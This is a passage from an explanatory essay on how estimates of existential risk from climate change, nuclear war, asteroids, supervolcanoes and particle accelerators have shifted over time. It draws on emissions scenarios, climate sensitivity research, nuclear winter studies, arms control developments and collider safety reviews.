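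Most people outside the field of existential risk rank climate change far higher. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people in 19 countries about five threats to their country, and climate change came first, with a median of 75% calling it a major threat. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, experts ranked extreme weather as the top global risk for the next ten years. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) cites an international survey of young people in which 45% said that thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives.

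Most of this gap exists because the rankings cover different outcomes. Pew asked about threats to a country, and the World Economic Forum counts anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Warming can easily do that without ending humanity. Bostrom classed moderate warming as an "endurable" global risk, along with worldwide recessions and the loss of biodiversity. The 2015 Global Challenges report gave climate change a 5% chance of causing severe global instability and a 0.01% chance of causing permanent collapse or the end of human life. Someone can consistently believe that climate change will do more harm this century than anything else on the list and that it is one of the less likely causes of extinction.

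### Three steps from emissions to damage

Ord divides the estimate into three steps: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. The second step depends on climate sensitivity. Before the industrial revolution, the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If $C$ is the new concentration and $S$ the sensitivity, the eventual warming is roughly

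$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{280}\right)$$

Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, each doubling adds the same amount of warming. At 560 parts per million, the warming is $S$. At 700, the concentration has risen by a factor of 2.5, or about 1.32 doublings, so a sensitivity of 3°C gives about 4.0°C of warming and a sensitivity of 4.5°C gives about 5.9°C.

The formula leaves out methane and other greenhouse gases, and it gives the temperature after the oceans have finished warming, which takes centuries. But it shows why the worst cases matter so much for existential risk. In this example, higher climate sensitivity than expected adds almost 2°C, even if emissions are exactly as predicted.

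### Emissions below the worst pathway

Many of the worst climate predictions assumed RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that climate scientists used. By 2024, Ord thought the world was clearly heading for somewhere between the two lowest. This fell short of the faster cuts some had hoped for, but it lowered the existential risk.

Newer work supports this. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, designed the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next major international assessment. They judged that the highest emissions in the previous set had become implausible, because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have followed a lower path. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the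 same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the previous set (SSP5-8.5, successor to RCP8.5) | About 7,600 billion tonnes | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| Highest in the new set | About 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Policies frozen at 2025 levels | About 2,810 billion tonnes | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |

The new highest scenario would put the 2100 concentration near the 700 parts per million in the example above if slightly more than half of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air.

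Ord credited the lower emissions to action on climate change, but Hausfather's figures suggest that action deserves less than half the credit. Projected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under SSP5-8.5, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress in cutting emissions. The other 1.0°C exists because SSP5-8.5 was a worst case that was never very likely. Both technology and policy contributed to the 0.7°C, since solar panels and batteries became cheap enough to compete with coal, though subsidies helped lower their prices.

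The new scenarios do not rule out extreme warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave them no probabilities and called plausibility a subjective judgment. Their scenarios also assume that climate change does not itself disrupt the economy, an assumption that matters most in the hottest ones. Ending the projections in 2100 is also arbitrary. With policies frozen at 2025 levels, Hausfather estimated about a 3% chance of passing 4°C by 2100 but a 25% chance by 2150. In the highest scenario, the chances by 2150 were about 60% for passing 4°C and about 20% for passing 5°C.

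Others expect less warming. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) selected scenarios consistent with recent emissions and near-term energy projections. Their median warming was 2.1°C by 2100, and none had a central estimate above 3°C. The frozen-policy scenario, which its designers meant as a benchmark rather than a forecast, is warmer partly because it assumes that governments take no further climate action for the rest of the century.

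### How strongly the climate responds

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change in ways that are difficult to predict. When Ord wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considered it likely that a doubling would cause 1.5–4.5°C of warming, a range that had hardly changed in 40 years. "Likely" meant about a two-thirds chance, which left roughly a one in six chance that a doubling would cause more than 4.5°C. Ord had thought much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility.

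In its next assessment, the IPCC narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%. At 700 parts per million, the old range gives 2.0–5.9°C of warming and the new one 3.3–5.3°C. The bottom of the range rose by more than the top fell, so the revision gave little reason to expect less ordinary climate damage. It lowered the estimated existential risk because it made the most extreme temperatures less likely. Unlike the change in emissions, the revision came entirely from learning more about the climate.

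*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credited the IPCC with a widely cited figure, an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, but the Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* attributes it to a separate 2020 study, which gave it as an upper limit ("up to an 18% chance"). The figure also fits poorly with the IPCC's own range, because if there is about a one in six chance of a value above 4°C, the chance of one above 4.5°C must be smaller. If the 18% figure were right, the chance of a very sensitive climate would not have fallen since Ord's book.

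The record heat of 2023 and 2024 revived the argument over climate sensitivity. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues argued in 2025 that it is about 4.5°C. The disagreement is hard to settle because aerosols, small particles in air pollution, have offset some past warming by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. A sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling would have warmed about as much so far as a less sensitive one with weak cooling.

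Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, tested whether the recent heat should change estimates of climate sensitivity. They compared 31 climate models and found that those with more warming since 1975 also had a higher "transient climate response", the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. They then used the observed warming up to 2024 to estimate the actual response. The recent hot years raised their estimate only slightly, to 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28–2.33°C, almost the same as the IPCC's range of 1.2–2.4°C.

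This is reassuring about the next several decades, but less so about the long run. Carbon dioxide rising at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, which is too short a time for the deep ocean to warm fully, so two climates with the same transient response can end up at different temperatures. The last ice age provides a separate check on high estimates of sensitivity, because carbon dioxide was low then and a model that is too sensitive makes the ice age colder than the geological evidence allows. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), this check limits the high end more tightly than the recent temperature record can.

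Other new evidence counts mainly against low climate sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models with low sensitivity could not reproduce the growing gap that satellites measured from 2001 to 2023 between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* acknowledges that researchers do not fully understand why the gap is growing faster than expected. The next IPCC report is due in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. Until then, the case for Ord's second revision still looks good, but evidence of unexpectedly high sensitivity would weaken it.

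### Why the Earth is unlikely to become Venus

The scenario on Bostrom's list was much more extreme than anything in the table above. He imagined that warming might strongly reinforce itself, as it may have done on Venus, where the surface is about 450°C. He hoped that people would have the technology to stop this before it became truly dangerous.

A runaway greenhouse effect begins when a planet can no longer radiate heat as fast as it absorbs it. A warmer surface normally radiates more heat to space. But as the oceans evaporate, water vapour blocks more of that radiation, until the escaping heat levels off at somewhat more than 280 watts per square metre. If the planet absorbs more than this, further warming can't restore the balance, and the oceans boil away.

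The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, well below the level that would cause a runaway greenhouse effect and boil away the oceans. Carbon dioxide traps heat, but it could increase the amount of sunlight absorbed only indirectly, for example by melting ice or thinning clouds so that the Earth reflects less. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the evidence in 2012 and concluded that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to cause a full runaway even in principle, although they could not completely rule it out. The planet's history also suggests that a runaway is unlikely, since the Earth was probably at least 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago than it is now and still kept its oceans.

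A "moist greenhouse" is less extreme and would be easier to trigger. The upper atmosphere becomes so wet that the planet slowly loses its water to space, though the oceans don't boil. People would die of the heat long before the water ran out. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2016 model study in which a cloud feedback tipped a planet into this state, with an average sea surface temperature above 57°C. But the simulated planet had no land, and the change required about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Reaching that level would take roughly four times the emissions in the new highest scenario to 2100.

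Kemp and colleagues also mention simulations in which low, flat clouds over the oceans suddenly break up and add about 8°C of warming. At the time, they could say that carbon dioxide might approach the necessary level by 2100. That level was about 1,200 parts per million in the original simulations, and the new scenarios make reaching it this century much less likely. Carbon dioxide could still rise that high if emissions stayed high long after 2100.

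### The case for taking extreme warming more seriously

Ord's two revisions concern emissions and climate sensitivity. He reported no similar progress on the third and most uncertain step, from warming to damage. In his 2020 book he argued that even after 20°C of warming, many coastal and some high-altitude regions would still be cool enough to live in. Warming on that scale would be a disaster worse than any in history, but he couldn't find a convincing way for the heat alone to kill everyone or end civilisation for good. His 1 in 1,000 estimate largely reflected the chance that he had missed something.

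Kemp and colleagues think researchers have studied catastrophic climate change too little. There are few estimates of the total damage from warming of 3°C or more, and none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had focused on catastrophic climate change. Among 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% discussed extreme effects or crises that spread through migration, famine or conflict. Kemp and colleagues blame the international focus on 1.5°C and 2°C, and a scientific culture of avoiding sounding alarmist.

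"Climate Endgame" (2022) argues that the worst harm from climate change is likely to come through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, so its case doesn't depend on heat killing everyone directly. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, for example, the annual chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Food shortages could then help bring down already weak governments. By about 2070, around two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today, and many of the hottest places would be in countries that are already unstable. A damaged climate might also stop survivors of another disaster, such as a nuclear war, from rebuilding.

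Burgess and colleagues agreed that catastrophic scenarios deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them, noting that the most extreme emissions scenarios accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They objected that the projection of two billion people assumed heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy. In what they considered a more plausible high-end future, with 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, the damage estimated using economic models was about 2–15% of world output, and average incomes would still more than double in most countries. They also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm, citing the forced sterilisations and abortions that followed predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s.

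The 2026 scenarios support Burgess and colleagues on emissions, because the new highest scenario has only about three-quarters of the emissions in the scenario behind the two billion figure. But *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already conceded that such high emissions looked unlikely. It argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the climate is more sensitive or emissions continue for longer, and that economic models are a poor guide to disasters unlike anything in their data. The number of times a scenario is mentioned is also weak evidence of whether anyone has studied how societies might collapse in it.

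They went on to divide the danger into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they calculated, there is still about a 5% chance of catastrophe overall:

$$1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is invented. With 99.9% for each layer, the result falls to 0.5%. The formula also assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions do little harm if the climate barely responds, and a well-prepared country can survive a severe drought. If a catastrophe required all five layers to go wrong, and they did so independently, the same 1% chances would multiply to one in ten billion. Neither extreme is realistic, because one failure can make the next more likely without making it certain. Kemp and colleagues also did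 not say that their 5% was a chance of extinction. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

Their case for more research is stronger than their case for a higher ranking. A low estimate could be wrong because there is little evidence about what happens above 3°C, but that lack of evidence doesn't show how wrong the estimate might be. They gave no probability of extinction to compare with Ord's.

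### Counting climate change as a contributor

The lists mostly assign each catastrophe to its immediate cause. If drought led two nuclear powers to fight and the war ended civilisation, most lists would count the disaster under nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues instead define an "extinction threat" as any plausible and significant contributor to total risk, so the same disaster would also count under climate change.

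One way to measure that contribution is to compare the total risk with what it would be in a world without warming. Suppose, for illustration, that warming is responsible for a fifth of Ord's 0.1% risk from nuclear war, a twentieth of his 3.3% from engineered pandemics and a hundredth of his 10% from AI, because governments under strain cooperate less and take more chances. Adding these contributions to the 0.1% he gave climate change directly raises its share by about 0.29 percentage points to 0.39%, almost four times as high. Most of the increase comes from pandemics and AI, because Ord's estimates for those risks are much larger.

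On those numbers, climate change would rank above the direct risk from nuclear war but far below engineered pandemics. To match the 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics, it would have to account for about a fifth of all existential risk on Ord's list. A fair ranking would also have to count the indirect effects of the other risks, such as the chance that a nuclear war makes a pandemic or a reckless AI project more likely. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, because a single catastrophe could be counted under several causes.

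## Nuclear war, asteroids and particle accelerators

Changes in the estimates for nuclear war, asteroids and particle accelerators are easier to explain than changes for AI or engineered diseases. Analysts can count warheads, astronomers can count asteroids, and physicists can compare their experiments with natural collisions. The treaties, surveys and safety reviews that might have changed people's minds also have exact dates.

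### Why Bostrom ranked nuclear war second

Like the estimate for AI, the estimate for nuclear war has two parts: the chance of a large nuclear war and the chance that such a war causes human extinction. Crises and treaties mostly affect the first part. The second depends on the size of the arsenals, the climate afterwards and whether survivors can find food.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and nuclear experts disagreed more about whether a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen. The experts gave a nuclear catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts' figures also imply that about one in 15 such catastrophes would end in extinction, almost four times the superforecasters' implied rate of about one in 54.

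In 2002, Bostrom gave four reasons for taking seriously the possibility that nuclear war could cause human extinction. Nobody could be sure that people would survive. The effect on the climate was poorly understood. Other countries might one day build arsenals larger than those of the Cold War, since the world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, ten times as much as its warheads contained. Even if some people survived at first, civilisation could collapse, and humans living in stone-age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than other animals.

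The first reason shows only that the risk isn't zero, which is also true of many dangers that Bostrom ranked much lower. The other three are better, but are mostly about what people didn't know. He didn't think every nuclear war was an existential risk, and gave a war between India and Pakistan as a counterexample.

### Three rounds of nuclear winter research

Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war could cool the interiors of continents to between −15°C and −25°C. A group of biologists who considered the consequences wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

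Turco and Sagan's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store a lot of heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions were now extremely unlikely, although the cooling could still ruin harvests. The science was still roughly at this point when Bostrom called the effect on the climate poorly understood.

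Alan Robock and two colleagues re-examined nuclear winter in 2007 with a modern climate model. In their worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet by an average of 7–8°C, and it was still about 4°C colder after ten years. The soot stayed up longer than earlier researchers had expected because sunlight warmed it and made it rise. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others added crops, livestock and fishing to the calculation. They estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan.

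Some researchers dispute the amount of soot in these studies. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn. No one can settle this with an experiment, though very large forest fires provide some evidence.

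Even the worst of these results falls well short of extinction. More than a billion people survive in the 2022 study, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand can still grow a lot of food. Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 study, told the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012 that the chance of the worst case killing everyone was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the higher of these by the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe gives a 1 in 250,000 risk of extinction by 2100.

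Nuclear war fell in the rankings while climate research was making it look deadlier. The new studies greatly raised estimates of how many people might starve, but gave little support to the idea that humanity would go extinct.

### Fewer warheads, and Ord's 1 in 1,000

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025) to 12,187 by January 2026 (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). SIPRI is a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict and arms control.

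These cuts came too early to explain the lower ranking. Kristensen and colleagues point out that countries made the overwhelming majority of them in the 1990s, before Bostrom put nuclear war second. The danger also shrinks more slowly than the number of warheads, because a country with many times more weapons than targets can scrap a lot of them and still burn the same cities. The worst case in the 2022 study assumed 4,400 warheads. SIPRI estimates that countries had 4,012 deployed on missiles and aircraft at the start of 2026, with thousands more in storage.

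Ord later explained that he had put the risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 in his 2020 estimate partly because there was no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. He had also noted in the book that no researcher then studying nuclear winter was on record as expecting it to kill everyone.

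Ord's figure is still 250 times higher than the 1 in 250,000 above. Some of the gap exists because he also counted a collapse from which survivors never recover. Much of the rest has to come from things the climate models leave out, such as larger future arsenals or an effect nobody has thought of. His estimate for climate change was the same size and rested on similar reasoning.

By February 2024 Ord thought the risk of nuclear war had risen, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers "substantially closer to the brink". Some people in the West had called for a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. Ord thought this was less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, and tension had eased from its peak, but the situation was worse than anyone had anticipated when he wrote his book.

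His second reason was that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, would expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Ord thought stockpiles would then most likely grow, "perhaps a long way", which would weaken his main reason for keeping the estimate low. His third reason was that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped supporting that work, and experts were leaving the field.

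The war in Ukraine mainly affected the chance of a nuclear war, while larger arsenals would also make such a war deadlier. The effect of the lost funding is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the lost work would have reduced the risk. An estimate of the risk over a whole century should already allow for a few serious crises, so a single crisis justifies raising it only moderately.

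### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. President Trump declined to extend the limits that day and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Six days later, Russia promised to stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

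The treaty had already lost some of its value by then. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the US State Department thought Russia had probably gone slightly over the warhead limit near the end of 2025, but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

Since New START expired, diplomacy has produced more statements than negotiations. A few days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In May, Trump proposed a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads to President Xi and described the reply as very positive, according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*. At the end of September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia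 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first talks between the leaders of all three countries. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, reported that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

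Ord's forecast of growing stockpiles has so far come true only to a small extent. The total number of warheads is still falling, because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. But the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). This was the ninth annual increase in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

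Kristensen and Korda had reassessed Russia's forces using new information, so some of the warheads behind that rise of 130 may have existed the year before. If so, that part of the rise doesn't reflect greater danger. China's increase, from about 600 to 620, is more clearly real. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years, but even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. The end of the treaty also cut off a source of official data, which makes new estimates less reliable.

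The planned changes to American nuclear strategy could move the two parts of the estimate in opposite directions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to give the president more options for using small numbers of tactical weapons in a regional war. The Pentagon would also put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a goal that has long driven arms races. If these plans work as intended, the United States would have less need for a larger strategic arsenal. But a president with more options for limited strikes might be more willing to order one, and nobody knows whether the war would stay limited.

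None of these events is nearly large enough to change nuclear war's place on Ord's list.

### How astronomers lowered the asteroid risk by looking

In 2002 Bostrom ranked an asteroid or comet impact tenth of eleven. He thought an object would probably have to be 3–10 kilometres across to kill everyone. He cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous objects.

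In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth, which helped persuade the US Congress to take impacts seriously. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. In 2011 it announced that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%. None of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

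The effect on the estimate is simple to calculate. If the chance of an impact in an average century is $p$, and astronomers have found and cleared a fraction $f$ of the asteroids, the remaining chance is about

$$p(1-f)$$

With $p$ at 1 in 5,000 and $f$ at 95%, roughly the share found by the time Ord wrote his book, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are no more likely to hit than the others. Some people would survive most impacts of this size, so the risk of extinction is lower still. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from all asteroids and comets at one in a million for the next century.

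The fall in the estimated risk from asteroids came entirely from new evidence, which could also have raised the estimate. In early 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 3%. Within a week, more observations had reduced the estimate to almost nothing, although the asteroid's orbit had not changed.

Deflecting an asteroid would reduce the danger itself. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. This was a useful test, but an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity would be at least thousands of times heavier. Comets from the outer solar system are also a danger, because they can arrive with little warning and aren't in catalogues of near-Earth asteroids.

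The search barely affected the ranking. Impacts were near the bottom before most of the results came in, and they stayed there.

### Supervolcanoes

Bostrom's 2002 list included asteroids but not supervolcanoes, which appeared in the Global Challenges report in 2015 and in Ord's book in 2020. Ord estimated the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, 100 times the risk from asteroids. Supervolcanoes therefore make up nearly all of the combined entry for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars.

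The largest eruptions throw out more than a trillion tonnes of rock and ash. Like soot from burning cities, the sulphur they release into the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. In 2004 geologists estimated that such eruptions happen once every 45,000 to 714,000 years. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated a much shorter interval of about 17,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 170 per century. The uncertainty is still large, with a range of about 5,000 to 48,000 years.

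Researchers came to see the eruptions as more frequent but less deadly. In the 1990s some proposed that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity, citing genetic evidence that the human population had once been very small. Archaeologists have since found no obvious break in human activity in southern Africa during the eruption, and sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa.

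Both kinds of research provided new evidence about a danger that had not changed, one raising the estimate and the other lowering it. Neither clearly explains why the entry appeared. Bostrom listed the scenarios he found most plausible, while Ord's book tried to cover natural risks systematically, including exploding stars, which he thought about 100,000 times less dangerous than supervolcanoes. The entry could therefore have been added because the list became longer.

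Supervolcanoes now rank above asteroids largely because people can do less about them. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path a century ahead, but geologists can't say which volcano will erupt or when, and nobody has a tested way to prevent an eruption.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival show

Adding up known natural dangers could miss one that nobody has discovered. The length of time that humans have already survived provides a check, because it covers every natural danger at once. If the risk of natural extinction is $r$ per century, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is

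$$(1-r)^n$$

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. At 0.1% it would be about 13.5%, and at 0.01% about 82%. Our survival therefore almost rules out a risk of 1%, and is about six times as likely at 0.01% as at 0.1%.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall published a version of this argument in 2019. They concluded that the annual risk of natural extinction was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.1% per century. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they found that the risk was probably below about 0.01% per century.

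The obvious objection is that only survivors can ask this question. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to notice, so every species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however dangerous its world. On this view, our record is no more informative about the risk of extinction than a survey of surviving players is about the danger of Russian roulette.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied that the objection explains why survivors see a record of survival, but not why the record is so long, since survivors could also see a shorter one. If people could have asked the question at any time in their history and the risk were 1% per century, most of those who asked would belong to a species only about 10,000 years old. The chance of the species being more than 200,000 years old would again be about two in a billion.

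This reply is weaker if nobody could have asked the question much earlier. If it always takes about 200,000 years to develop science, everyone who can do the calculation will find a record of survival at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered models of this kind and thought any bias was unlikely to matter much. They also compared their limits with the records of other species, which are less open to the objection because we could have been here to study those species even if they had died out much faster. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.01% per century.

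The argument from humanity's survival record doesn't apply to dangers that people created. The world has gone 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test without a nuclear war. If the chance of one were 1% a year, or 63% over a century, there would still have been a 46% chance of getting through those 77 years. The survival record is the main reason that natural pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes rank near the bottom of recent lists. No comparable record limits the estimates for nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI.

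### The particle accelerator scare

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. A reader wrote to *Scientific American* asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possibility, the "strangelet". Newspapers soon asked whether the machine could destroy the Earth.

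A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, they would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until they had converted the whole planet into strange matter. Positively charged strangelets would repel nuclei and so be harmless.

The second worry was that a tiny black hole would sink to the centre of the Earth and slowly consume it. The third was vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Bostrom included all three under "physics disasters", which he ranked eighth.

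Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Their main argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Some of those collisions are as energetic as the collider's, and they haven't destroyed the Moon. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Moon at great speed and might break up, whereas one made when two beams meet head-on could be almost at rest.

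Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, addressed this gap in a separate paper. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in deep space, and any strangelets produced there could drift slowly into stars. If those strangelets were dangerous, stars would explode far more often than astronomers observe. The physicists used the observed rate to calculate that the risk from the Brookhaven collider was at most about 1 in 50 million.

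In *Our Final Century*, Rees multiplied the 1 in 50 million risk by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Few laboratories could get permission for an experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. Physicists could reply that 1 in 50 million was only an upper limit from one argument, and that they thought the true risk was far smaller or zero.

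Vacuum decay needed a different argument, because nobody could survive to observe it. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom based one on when the Earth formed. If something often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike any given place less than once in a billion years.

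CERN reviewed the safety of its own, more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2003 and again in 2008. The collider could make microscopic black holes if some theories with extra dimensions of space were correct. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined what would happen if they did not. Cosmic rays would also make such black holes, and dense stars called white dwarfs and neutron stars would trap them. Many of these stars have survived for more than a billion years, so dangerous black holes can't be forming. The 2008 review also calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes.

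By then, results from Brookhaven had also shown that its collisions behaved like an extremely hot fireball, in which a strangelet is about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would be hotter still, and so even less likely to make one.

A very small calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote the chance of a disaster $X$ as

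$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $A$ means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose an argument shows that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. These invented values give a total risk of about one in ten million, 100 times higher than the argument's own result. Several independent arguments help, because they would all have to be wrong. That is a good reason to trust the 2008 review more than a single calculation. A weaker point is that the reviewers were physicists, some of whom worked for the laboratory they were judging.

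Opponents sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider but failed, and it began high-energy collisions in 2010. Physics disasters later had no entry of their own in the Global Challenges report or on Ord's list. New evidence partly explains their absence, since the safety arguments about black holes and strangelets were much stronger in 2008 than in 1999.

Bostrom already knew about the cosmic-ray argument in 2002 and called it reassuring. He kept particle accelerators on his list mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so a future experiment might be dangerous in a way nobody had imagined, which the safety reviews could not rule out. On later lists, a danger of that kind would fall under unforeseen risks, which Ord put at 1 in 30.

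## Who made the lists and where their attention and money went

Before 2022, only four of the main lists ranked the dangers or gave each one a probability: Bostrom's in 2002, the Oxford survey in 2008, the Global Challenges report in 2015 and Ord's in 2020. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute three years after his list appeared, and people from the institute wrote or helped to write the other three. The rankings could therefore partly reflect what a small group found interesting and what its donors would fund.

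### From a mailing list to an Oxford institute

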